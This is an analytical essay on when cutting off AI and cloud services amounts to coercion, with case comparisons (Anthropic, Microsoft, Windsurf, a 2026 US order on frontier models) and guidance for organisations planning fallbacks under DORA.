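On this definition, a cutoff imposed without conditions isn't coercion, however much damage it does, and neither is a threat that fails. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand, so he only attempted to coerce the company. Some philosophers drop the requirement of success, because whether a victim gives in may depend only on their mood that day. Anyone reviewing an official's conduct should drop it too, because otherwise their judgment of the official will depend on how brave the company was.

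The harder problem is telling a threat from an offer, because any offer can be reworded as a threat. A company selling a life-saving drug could, like a robber, say "your money or your life". The usual solution is that a threat leaves people worse off than some baseline and an offer doesn't. Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and he saw that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. If a slave owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip one beating in return for a favour, the offer makes the slave better off than predicted but still leaves him worse off than morality requires.

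Cutoffs have the same ambiguity. Suppose a provider tells a hospital that it will end the service next month unless the hospital drops a lawsuit against it. If the baseline is what the hospital expected, which was for the service to continue, this is a threat. But if the contract lets either side leave with thirty days' notice, the provider is only declining to renew a favour. Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected to baselines drawn from what usually happens. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) recounts an example in which a merchant raises prices, which leaves customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred to ask how things would stand without the proposer. By that test hardly any cutoff is a threat, because without the provider there would have been no service to lose. This seems wrong for a hospital that has spent two years fitting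 its software around one model and turned down others to do so.

When what would normally happen differs from what morally should happen, Nozick judged a proposal against whichever the recipient prefers. If the recipient's preference set the baseline more generally, far too much would count as coercion. People who don't pay their electricity bills would prefer free electricity, but a power company that threatens to disconnect them isn't coercing them in the ordinary sense.

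Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) gives a more usable two-part test. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means the proposer would violate their rights. It coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. A hacker has no right to help with a break-in, so a ban isn't a threat under the first part. The second part depends on the recipient's alternatives. A hospital can refuse the provider's demand about the lawsuit if it has a tested second model, but probably can't otherwise.

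The best objection to Wertheimer is that a reviewer has to answer the moral question before judging whether a cutoff is coercive. The US government thinks the International Criminal Court (ICC) should not prosecute Israelis, while the court's members think Khan was doing his job. They would therefore disagree about whether he had a right to continue unhindered, and so about whether anyone threatened him. The test also fits badly with justified coercion. If coercion means making people worse off than they ought to be, it is hard to explain how a police officer can rightly coerce a thief.

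### What the decision-maker wants

Grant Lamond locates the wrong of coercion in the coercer's intention to impose something on another person because it is unwelcome. This gives a good practical test for a cutoff, which is whether it would still serve its purpose if the target didn't mind. Anthropic wanted the attacks to stop, so closing the hackers' accounts would have served its purpose even if they hadn't minded. A government that cuts off a court to make its judges reconsider is relying on the judges to mind.

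Purpose also matters when the provider owes the customer nothing. Governments sometimes attach conditions to a benefit they could lawfully withhold. *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA* (2012), by the American legal scholar Mitchell Berman, describes an account of how such offers can still be impermissible because they are coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole*, a 1987 case on highway money, the US Supreme Court similarly suggested that conditions on federal grants might be illegitimate if they are unrelated to the purpose of the grant. So a provider's right to end a contract doesn't show that it may use that right to extract whatever it likes.

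Stephen White adds that a conditional threat shifts responsibility for the harm onto the person who receives it. Something like this seems to have happened at the court in The Hague. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026) recounts that Microsoft corrected its evidence to the British Parliament after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service entirely. If the reports are right, the court did disconnect its own prosecutor, as Microsoft had first told MPs, but only to avoid losing all service. Microsoft in turn faced American penalties, so the court ended up carrying out a demand that started in Washington.

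A cutoff's purpose is hard to judge because outsiders can't see it. Whoever drafts the order can state a respectable purpose, and many decisions have several. Good intentions also do little for the customer, since a mistaken security shutdown stops a hospital's software just as a malicious one does. But a reviewer can infer some of the purpose from the record, above all from what the decision-maker would accept as a reason to restore the service.

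### Power that nobody uses

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free when nobody dominates them, and that domination means being subject to another's arbitrary power to interfere. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The slave still isn't free, because he depends on his master's permission. In the same way, a foreign ministry that runs on an American model may never lose access to it and still depend on Washington's goodwill. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, said Europeans had always known this but "never really felt" it until June (quoted in Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

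Critics reply that this standard is far too broad. The residents of a street, for example, could band together and overpower any one neighbour. If the ability to interfere were enough to count as domination, everybody would always be dominated, and the theory could no longer distinguish free people from unfree ones. The objection is especially strong for hosted services, because every provider can cut off any customer and uses that same ability to stop hackers.

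Pettit's word "arbitrary" partly answers this. If a provider has to give reasons, follow published rules and face a court, its power over the customer is less like a master's. Chavez's counterexample is SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service without any order from the US government. It could do this because it controlled the service and set the terms. But Pettit's theory is about the arrangement between provider and customer, so it can explain why a ministry should worry about its position but can't settle whether a particular cutoff in June was justified.

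Past use of a power affects later threats. The philosophy paper *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* argues that Nozick and most of his successors pay too little attention to what makes a threat work. A child with a water pistol can meet all of Nozick's requirements for a coercer. A robber with a convincing imitation gun can take a wallet because other people have shown what real guns do. By the same reasoning, a government that has once switched off a model can make its next threat quietly.

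### Five questions for a reviewer

A court, auditor or parliamentary committee can ask for documents, though it can't measure domination or observe intent. Five questions cover most of the factors the theories identify.

1. Is the harm tied to this customer's conduct? The provider's logs, its notice to the customer or the reasons for a sanctions listing should show what the customer did.
2. Is the measure no wider than the harm? The order and the list of affected accounts show how far it went, and internal memos may show which narrower options somebody considered. Chavez argues that when a government restricts a whole model or service, it should justify the breadth and choose the narrowest form that meets the concern.
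3. Does restoration depend on ending the harm or on an unrelated concession? Letters, draft contracts and the terms of return are the best evidence.
4. Can the customer contest the evidence? A reviewer needs to know whether the customer saw it, when, and who heard the reply.
5. Who else loses service? The provider's records should list users who did nothing and lost access anyway.

The answers to these questions shouldn't simply be added up into a score. A demand for an unrelated concession is the best sign of coercion, whereas a cutoff that is broad or harms bystanders may only mean that somebody was careless or afraid of a fine. If the customer had no chance to reply, the other answers are less reliable because they come from one side.

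### Cutting off a rival

Providers also drop customers for business reasons, and these cases don't fit protection or coercion very well. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, according to The State of AI. Windsurf makes an AI coding tool, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed the expected purchase was the main reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

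The shortage can't be the whole explanation. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity and Anthropic had refused (*Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*). Windsurf soon found other companies to run the Claude 3 models for it, but couldn't get the newer Claude 4. In the meantime, it removed direct access to the affected models for users on its free plan and on trials of its paid plan, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. Windsurf had lost the service over a purchase by OpenAI that later fell through.

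Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf didn't protect anyone from misuse. There is no evidence that Anthropic demanded anything of Windsurf, so on Nozick's definition it didn't coerce the company. Businesses often decline to supply a rival. The real complaint is that Anthropic gave only five days' notice, which is very little time for a company whose product depends on the model. Other start-ups may also have concluded that they could lose access to Claude if they sold to OpenAI, whether or not Anthropic intended that message.

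Two months later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own API access, this time citing the customer's conduct. It said OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool while preparing GPT-5, and its commercial terms forbid using the models to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI's spokesperson described the access as a way to do industry-standard benchmarking and improve safety (Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*). Even if Anthropic was right about the breach, the rule protects its market position, so a cutoff isn't a safety measure just because it responds to the customer's conduct.

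OpenAI handled a similar case more gently in 2026. After SpaceX acquired the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. That was 76 days' notice, against fewer than five for Windsurf, and *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says it was the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI explained that Elon Musk's other companies had broken its terms, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow them. That is a prediction about the new owner. Cursor itself had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. Rivalry is an obvious second motive, because SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. But within hours a co-founder of Anthropic, which also competes with xAI, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, so competition doesn't force a provider to drop a rival's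 tool.

### The questions applied

In the Department of War case, the government excluded a supplier, Anthropic, so the questions apply to the company's conduct and to the people who lost access to Claude.

| Cutoff | Tied to conduct? | No wider than the harm? | What would restore service? | Could the target contest the evidence? | Who else lost out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage hackers, 2025 | Yes | Yes, account by account | Nothing known | Only by appealing to Anthropic | Nobody known |
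| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Mainly its owner's | No, the whole bank | A US licence or removal from the list | Not before it failed | Savers, staff and trustees |
| Nayara, 2025 | Disputed | No, it included office email | Microsoft restored it before a court hearing | Yes, in Delhi | Office staff |
| Khan's mailbox, 2025 | Yes, his work as prosecutor | Roughly, one official | In effect, a change in the court's policy | Not through Microsoft | Colleagues whose partners withdrew |
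| Unit 8200, 2025 | Yes | Yes, selected subscriptions | No terms published | Unclear | Nobody known |
| Department of War and Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, its contract limits | No, it spread to civilian agencies | Accepting all lawful uses | Yes, in two courts, but afterwards | Agencies using Claude |
| Windsurf, 2025 | No, a reported buyer's | No, all its direct users felt it | No terms published | No public route | Free and trial users |

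The bans on the hackers and Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 count as protective. Both responded to what the customers had done, and neither provider asked for anything except that they stop. However, Unit 8200's own account of the evidence is missing, and Microsoft's reviewers never saw the unit's files.

The Department's exclusion of Anthropic looks coercive, mostly because Hegseth offered to drop the matter if the company signed. The ban also reached agencies that had no part in the dispute, so it went beyond a decision to buy elsewhere, which wouldn't have been coercive.

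In the case of the two companies with Russian ties, a reviewer could fairly call the sanctions coercive towards Moscow, and perhaps justified, but still find that the providers cut off more than the sanctions' purpose required.

Khan's row shows a weakness in the questions. The sanctions were tied to his conduct, they covered a single official, and the US government could say that they would end once the harm did. They seem to pass on three counts, but only because the answers rest on the American view that prosecuting Israelis is a harm. The reviewer has to name the rule that makes the conduct harmful and check whether it binds the customer. Hacking breaks the usage policy that the hackers accepted. Khan hadn't broken Microsoft's policy, and the treaty that governs his work required him to investigate. Judged by those rules, the sanctions demanded that he give up his duties, a concession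 unrelated to Microsoft's service.

### The June order

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to judge because it affected at least two groups in different ways. The customers' conduct had not caused it, since the problem lay in the model. Chavez calls the order "less a switch thrown against any one country" than a general withdrawal from foreign markets. It was also much wider than the reported flaw. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Ordinary users had no way to challenge any of this.

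But nobody has shown that Washington asked a foreign customer or government for anything in return. Without a demand, there is no coercion of those customers in Nozick's sense. The order also fails Lamond's test, since nobody has identified a purpose that their displeasure served. This supports Reiners's view that fears of coercion were overblown. So does Washington's request that OpenAI, which had no dispute with the Pentagon, also limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Washington would have had little reason to ask this if it had wanted only to punish Anthropic.

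Anthropic is the other group, and the terms for restoring access went beyond fixing the jailbreak. A classifier that blocks the reported technique ends the harm. The company's other promises, such as computing power for government tests, don't, though they relate to the wider worry about hacking. Anthropic presents the package as partly existing work and partly its own proposals, which makes it look less like a concession that officials extracted. Still, a company whose best product is offline has a strong reason to make such offers. On balance, the order looks like a rushed safety measure that officials then used, perhaps without having planned to, to gain more control over the company.

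European critics mostly responded to the power that the order had displayed. Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026) condemned a decision "to restrict European access", though the order applied to every foreigner. The liberal group published it the day before a parliamentary debate on technological sovereignty that the group had requested. Horelli (2026), in *The Kill Switch*, went further, writing that Washington had again used technology "as a lever against its own allies", a claim about purpose that the record doesn't support. The European Commission was more careful. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Calls for AI sovereignty also crossed party lines. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, lists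 Gabriel Attal, from Emmanuel Macron's party, and the far-right politicians Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those who made them.

Some facts that Reiners reports weaken his own reassurance. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains, after France dropped its objections in return for informal guarantees that members wouldn't have to copy US chip controls. When Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, and he came home without even an informal promise. The refusal came with no demand, so it wasn't a threat. It may not have been a tactic either, since Chavez doubts that Washington could credibly promise never to cut anyone off. But it left Europe dependent on another government's restraint, which is the problem Pettit's theory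 describes, just after that restraint had failed. Reiners is probably right that Washington didn't mean to coerce its allies in June, but this is a weaker reason for calm than he suggests, because a future administration could use the same power to coerce them deliberately.

### Where the questions fail

When the evidence for a cutoff is secret, a reviewer can't settle the question about contesting it, and often can't settle the one about conduct either. Outsiders can't check the report that a Chinese-linked group had already used the June jailbreak, for example. A reviewer can still assume that the secret claim is true and ask what it would justify. Chinese use of the jailbreak would be a good reason to shut Fable 5 down for a few days and look for the accounts involved, but a poor reason to keep a Canadian hospital offline for more than two weeks. This method fails when the reason for the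 cutoff's scope is also secret, for instance if officials believed that the group was working through accounts in allied countries.

Mixed motives are more common than secret ones. Kaplan gave two reasons for dropping Windsurf, and one federal court read the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon as punishment for speech while another read it as a dispute over a contract term. A reviewer can ask whether the cutoff would have happened without the suspect motive, for example by checking whether a provider that cites a shortage treated other customers the same way. But such comparisons are rarely exact, and sometimes either motive alone would have been enough. The reviewer then has to report that both a legitimate and an illegitimate reason existed.

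Threats that nobody carries out are the worst gap, because they leave no cutoff to review. Chavez describes a banking case in which the US Treasury proposed in February 2026 to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble at home, so the proposal may only have hastened its end, but a record of completed American cutoffs wouldn't include the case.

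AI companies and their customers can also give in to pressure quietly. A ministry might drop a complaint, or a start-up might drop a buyer, because someone hinted that they could lose the service. If such hints work, there will be fewer cutoffs, so a low number of cutoffs can mean either restraint or successful pressure. To tell which, a reviewer would have to ask customers in confidence what they have given up to keep their access.

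## Preparing to lose a service

A ministry, bank or hospital that depends on a foreign provider can plan how it will work on the first day without the service, even though it can't prevent a cutoff like the one in June 2026. Having a tested substitute also makes it easier to resist a provider's threats.

### Listing every use

The organisation first needs a list of everything that would stop working. Direct uses are easy to find through contracts and invoices, but hidden ones are harder. A hospital may buy referral software from a local company without knowing that the software sends every letter to an American model.

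After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies check model names, aliases, routing logic and fallback behaviour. An alias is a name such as "newest version", which the provider can point at a different model overnight. Routing software picks a model for each request, often by price or difficulty. A company whose software always used the newest model could have started depending on Fable 5 the day it was released, without anyone deciding to.

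Network logs show which of a hospital's own programs contact a provider, but not which model a vendor calls from its own servers. The hospital therefore has to ask each vendor in writing which models and clouds it uses, and what its software does if one disappears. Those providers can depend on other providers in turn. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Microsoft's services failed for about a day in November 2026, and that the affected users included OpenAI and Anthropic. In February, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, caused a six-hour disruption that some customers may not have traced to Cloudflare.

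Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep an inventory of every process that depends on an outside technology provider and to update it after each major change. A hospital or ministry outside DORA's scope can still use its requirements as a checklist.

### Ranking uses by harm

The inventory becomes useful once the organisation has written down what happens without each service and how long it can bear the gap. An invented hospital might start like this:

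| Use | What it depends on | Harm if lost | Longest bearable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting urgent referrals | A vendor's software, which calls a hosted model | Doctors see urgent patients late | One hour |
| Email and shared files | An American office suite | Staff can't reach each other or read the emergency plan | A few hours |
| Dictated medical notes | A speech app that calls the same hosted model | Doctors type their notes | Some days |
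| Chatbot for staff questions | The hospital's own API key | Inconvenience | Weeks |

A system's size or price is a poor guide to its rank. On 16 November 2026 United Airlines delayed departures because pilots couldn't get a few numbers, the final aircraft weights (Kerravala, 2026, *Six days, six outages*).

Uses that share a provider also need to be ranked together, because they will fail at the same time. Doctors might manage typing notes one week and sorting referrals by hand another week, but not both at once.

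### Choosing a fallback

Each fallback protects against some cutoffs and not others. The times in this table assume that the organisation has already set the fallback up.

| Fallback | Time to take over | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Minutes to days | A second contract, extra programming and repeated tests | May depend on the same government, cloud or model as the first |
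| Open-weight model on the organisation's machines | Minutes to days | Hardware, electricity and specialist staff all year | Less capable than the best hosted models, and the organisation has to secure and update it |
| National cloud | Hours to days | Moving data and software, and often higher prices | Fewer AI services, and often American chips or software underneath |
| Manual working | Minutes to hours | Training and a lot of staff time | Slow, and staff lose the skill if they never practise |

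A second provider is usually the cheapest of the three technical options, because many providers charge mainly for use and an idle fallback receives few requests. But the organisation has to confirm that the second provider can handle the full load. If a large provider goes down, its other customers will rush to the same competitors, and a new or little-used account may have a low rate limit.

An organisation's best protection against a remote cutoff is to run an open-weight model on its own machines. The French telecoms company Orange compared running a Chinese model on European infrastructure to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, because the model sends no data abroad, according to Marchandon in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Running the model this way does secure access and data, but it doesn't ensure that the model's answers are reliable. A ministry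 that sends confidential papers to the hosted version of the same model gets none of this protection and adds a dependence on a Chinese provider.

A European customer that wants a strong downloadable model has a limited choice of European ones and will often end up with a Chinese one. Octave Klaba, chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, called Europe's open models "not impressive" and said that only Chinese ones remained in open source. That is an exaggeration, since Siemens also uses Nvidia's Nemotron.

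A national cloud protects against a foreign cloud company's decisions only if that company has no control over it. The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* notes that much of Europe's most advanced AI work still runs on American cloud infrastructure. The French defence group Thales agreed with Google Cloud in May 2026 to build a "sovereign cloud in Germany", according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Even when the seller is European, a buyer of such a service should ask who can change the software and whether the service would keep running if the American partner stopped sending updates.

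Moving to local software is also slow. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved roughly 80 per cent of its 30,000 or so government workstations off Microsoft Office by late 2025, according to a report in *The Register* cited by the blogger Dubach. A government that starts moving only after a cutoff will have to find other ways to work for a long time.

Doing the work by hand is the only fallback that needs no other technology company, but there can be too much work for staff to handle. If a hospital receives 400 referrals a day and a clinician needs five minutes for each, sorting them takes about 33 hours of work a day, which keeps four to five clinicians from seeing patients. The hospital may be able to accept that for two days but not for two months. Many organisations therefore need staff to cover the first hours and a tested backup model to take over after that.

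### When a fallback pays for itself

Suppose losing a service costs a bank €200,000 a day. Without a fallback, the bank needs 60 days to move to another provider, so a cutoff costs €12 million. With a fallback that costs €150,000 a year, the move takes 2 days and the cutoff costs €400,000. The fallback saves €11.6 million each time the bank needs it.

If *p* is the yearly chance of a cutoff, the fallback pays for itself when *p* × €11.6 million is more than €150,000. That happens when *p* is above about 1.3 per cent, or roughly one cutoff in 77 years. The threshold rises if the fallback is worse or the outage cheaper than the bank assumed:

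| Change to the example | Yearly chance needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.3% |
| Nobody tested the fallback, and the switch takes 20 days | 1.9% |
| Staff adapt, so the daily loss halves after 10 days | 2.3% |
| The fallback works in only half of all cutoffs | 2.6% |
| The fallback costs €400,000 a year | 3.4% |
| An outage costs only €50,000 a day | 5.2% |

Nobody has enough cases to calculate *p* reliably. A bank with a large shareholder who might face sanctions should assume a much higher chance than 1.3 per cent. An ordinary hospital in an allied country probably faces a lower chance of losing a whole provider, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that chance is above the threshold. Even in June, most Fable 5 customers could have moved to Anthropic's older models and resumed work in far less than 60 days.

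Ordinary outages strengthen the case for a fallback. In October 2026 a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours. At the example's €200,000 a day, a six-hour outage would cost €50,000, so a fallback that prevented three such losses a year would pay for itself even if no cutoff ever happened. But it would have to take over almost at once, and the two-day switch in the example is far too slow.

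The daily loss could also be much higher. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. New Relic benefits from a high figure, and a small hospital would lose far less. But a large bank that would lose millions a day can justify paying for a fallback even if a cutoff is very unlikely.

### When lives are at stake

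Suppose that one more patient dies for every ten days a hospital is without its referral software, because doctors see urgent cases late. A 60-day cutoff then causes six deaths, and a 2-day cutoff causes 0.2 on average. If the hospital would spend €2 million to save a life, these deaths are also equivalent to a loss of €200,000 a day. Adding this to the same financial loss halves the threshold to about 0.65 per cent.

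A bank can absorb €400,000 and may recover some of it later, but 0.2 expected deaths in the hospital means nearly a one in five chance that somebody dies during the two-day switch, even though the fallback worked as planned. If nurses can sort referrals on paper from the first hour, the hospital shouldn't accept that risk.

So where a gap in service can kill patients, the hospital should first decide how long a gap is safe, then look for the cheapest arrangement that stays within that limit. If no arrangement does, the hospital shouldn't make that task depend on a remote service. The budget still matters, because €150,000 also pays for nurses, who might save more lives than protection against a rare event. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap measures, such as printed forms and practice.

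### Two providers under one government

A second American provider protects a European customer against some causes of a cutoff but not others.

| Cause | Another model from the same provider | Second American provider | Provider outside the US | Copy on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of one model, as in June | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Mistaken ban on the customer | Lost | Works | Works | Works |
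| US order covering all advanced American models | Older models may work | Older models may work | Works | Works |
| US sanctions on the customer | Lost | Lost | May leave out of caution | Works, but American suppliers stop supporting it |
| Failure of a cloud that both providers use | Lost | Lost | Lost, if it uses that cloud too | Works |

Sanctions are the clearest case of two providers failing together, because a single listing binds every American company at once. If the International Criminal Court's software licence ended, replacing Microsoft with Google would not help. Even a European supplier may leave, as ProcoliX did.

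The earlier example can show the cost of choosing a backup provider under the same government as the main one. Suppose the yearly chance of losing the main provider is 3 per cent, made up of 2 per cent for events that affect only that company and 1 per cent for events that affect all American providers. A second American provider saves an average of €232,000 a year (2 per cent of €11.6 million), well above its cost of €150,000. A provider outside American reach saves €116,000 a year more, so it is the better choice if it works as well and its extra cost is less than that.

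DORA addresses shared dependence by requiring a financial firm to consider, before signing a contract for an important function, whether it would rely on several contracts with the same provider or with "closely connected" ones. Two competing American companies might pass that test, since they have no ties to each other. The firm also has to consider how effectively the law is enforced in a provider's home country. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro-area banks, went further in a July 2025 guide that pushes them to use several clouds, but the guide isn't binding (*ECB may force banks to rethink cloud just months after Dora*, 2025). A bank that follows it by combining Amazon and Microsoft would still have both clouds under the US government's authority.

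### Testing a replacement model

Replacing one language model with another can disrupt a customer's work. The same instructions produce different answers, and software that expects a fixed format may break. The new model may also refuse requests that the old one accepted, or make mistakes that staff haven't learned to look for. Greenberg Traurig adds that a company may need to check customer commitments, data-handling rules and sector regulations before it reroutes any work.

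The hospital can test a replacement on old referrals whose correct ranking it already knows. Suppose its present model misses 1 per cent of urgent cases. An equally good replacement would miss about three in a test of 300 urgent cases. If the hospital rejects any model with more than three misses, a model that really misses 3 per cent would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. But an equally good model would fail about a third of the time, so the hospital should use more cases if it has them.

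The result holds only for the versions tested, so the hospital has to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the fallback model or the hospital rewrites the model's instructions. It should do this on a schedule, because during a cutoff the staff will be under pressure to accept whatever model is still available.

### Rehearsing the switch

In a useful rehearsal, technicians block all traffic to the provider, first in a test system and then, at a quiet time, in the real one. They record what stops working, switch to the fallback, run it for several days and switch back. The scenario should assume that the provider gives no notice and that any email service it supplies is also cut off.

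Blocking the traffic in a rehearsal exposes a common mistake, a fallback that calls the same provider. For example, a bank may buy a second assistant from a different vendor without realising that both assistants use the same provider's model. In the rehearsal, both stop within seconds.

Backups need the same treatment. A copy in the same cloud account disappears with the account, and staff can't know a file will restore until they have restored it. A standby system can itself cause an outage. According to Kerravala, an outage at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, affected more than 10,000 companies on 13 November 2026 because of an unintended link between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases. DORA requires firms that restore data on their own systems to keep those systems physically and logically separate from the original system.

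Other signs of poor preparation are visible before any rehearsal. The plan may not name anyone who can order the switch, or the employee it lists as holding the fallback's password may have left. Lawyers may have finished their part while the technical staff have no realistic schedule, which RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* describes as common. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)* reports that early inspections led by the ECB repeatedly found plans that were too generic and untested. Orbiq sells compliance tools, so it benefits from that message, but the problem is familiar.

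The organisation should log when access stopped, who approved the switch, and which model handled each case, so that mistakes are easier to correct afterwards. If the fallback turns out to have missed urgent referrals, the hospital can find the patients concerned. The log also helps in a lawsuit or an audit. DORA requires financial firms to keep accessible records of what they did before and during a disruption.

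The plan, the contact list, the instructions for the model and the test cases should be stored where the provider can't block access to them. An emergency plan stored in the provider's cloud could become as hard to reach as Amsterdam Trade Bank's records were.

### What financial firms must plan for

DORA makes most of these steps compulsory for banks and insurers. They must assess how a severe disruption would affect each function and test their continuity plans at least once a year. They must also keep a register of all their technology contracts and have an exit strategy for services that support critical or important functions. Some small firms face lighter rules.

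A technical standard that supplements the act, also on EUR-Lex, sets out what the tests must cover. Firms have to consider a provider's insolvency or failure and, where relevant, political risks in its home country. The tests must challenge the plan's assumptions and check that important functions can run on the fallback for long enough. Firms must report any weaknesses to their management body. The standard dates from March 2024, so European regulators had included political risk in the tests more than two years before the June order.

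A separate standard requires each contract to have a documented exit plan that is realistic, rests on plausible scenarios and takes account of unexpected termination (*CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, as published by Advisera). After June 2026, a bank would find it hard to argue that a sudden foreign order is implausible.

Contracts for important functions must include a transition period in which the provider keeps supplying the service while the bank moves off it. This helps in a commercial dispute, such as Windsurf's. It is much weaker against a government order, because an American company will probably break a contract rather than break American law. The bank may win damages later, but it still needs a fallback that works without the provider's help.

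The ECB has been checking how banks apply these rules. In Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a banking supervisor writes that banks must promptly close their remaining gaps in managing outside providers and planning for continuity, and that inspectors will check on site. In July 2026 the ECB also asked banks to submit, by 31 October, action plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks, including a review of their reliance on other companies' software, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. Banks can also use that review to prepare for cutoffs.

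DORA also lets European regulators supervise critical technology providers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among them, but according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to qualify in future. Supervisors can inspect a provider and recommend changes, but they can't overrule the US government. Banks remain responsible for their own continuity, and have to consider the model developer even when they buy its model through another software company.

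### What organisations did after June 2026

Many large companies responded to the June order by saying they already used a variety of models. At the VivaTech conference in Paris the following week, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Marchandon that they mixed American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider. Siemens named Nemotron and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Renault said it worked with Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and DeepSeek, though it wasn't yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way.

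These statements describe what the companies had done before June. A company that uses several models may still lack a fallback. If one model writes software and another translates documents, losing either still stops a job. ChapsVision came closer to describing a fallback when it said that sovereignty means having a credible alternative ready if a key service disappears. None of the four published the results of a rehearsed switch, so outsiders can't tell how quickly they could change models.

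Other executives admitted that they had no substitute ready. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty and chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said that almost nobody had taken the idea of an American cutoff seriously before June (Birchall 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, in which 46 per cent of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets, though 43 per cent said that cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty.

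The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable", according to Raconteur. This is sensible for most of a company's work. A bank loses little if its marketing department spends a fortnight without the best model, and a costly local system for every task would use money it needs for payments and fraud checks. Warner similarly advised companies to reduce their most critical dependencies while alternatives mature, rather than abandon American technology overnight.

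## Setting limits on the power to cut off

Customers can prepare for a cutoff, but only providers and governments can limit the power to impose one. The limits they have adopted or proposed include promises in contracts, clouds run by local companies, European laws, exceptions in sanctions orders and access deals between allies. Most of these restrain a provider acting for its own reasons much better than they restrain a government ordering it to cut off access.

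### Microsoft's promise to go to court

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the news that Karim Khan had lost access to his mailbox, Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. The company said it would make this promise legally binding by writing it into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

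A bank, a private hospital or the International Criminal Court (ICC) gets no such contract. The promise also covers only orders to stop operations in Europe, which arguably excludes a sanctions listing that makes Microsoft drop one customer. It wouldn't have helped Europeans who used Fable 5 through Microsoft's cloud, because the June order went to Anthropic. As far as outsiders know, no government has ordered Microsoft to stop its European cloud, so the promise is untested.

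Critics object that an American company has to obey American law whatever its contracts say. Microsoft promised only to fight an order, not to keep the service running in the meantime, so its wording allows for this. A lawsuit can still work, as when a judge suspended the government's measures against Anthropic 27 days after President Trump announced them. But the June order lasted only 18 days, so at that pace a court would have ruled after it ended. Microsoft's promise may be more useful as a deterrent, because officials who expect to defend an order before a judge have a reason to write a narrower one.

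The flyingpenguin blog post *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* calls the pledge hollow partly because it leaves out warrants that force Microsoft to hand over data. But Microsoft had already promised separately to challenge government demands for the data of European companies and public bodies where it has a legal basis, and to compensate customers if it discloses data in breach of EU law. It also lets customers encrypt their data with keys it doesn't control. This keeps Microsoft from reading the files, but customers still lose access to them if their accounts are suspended.

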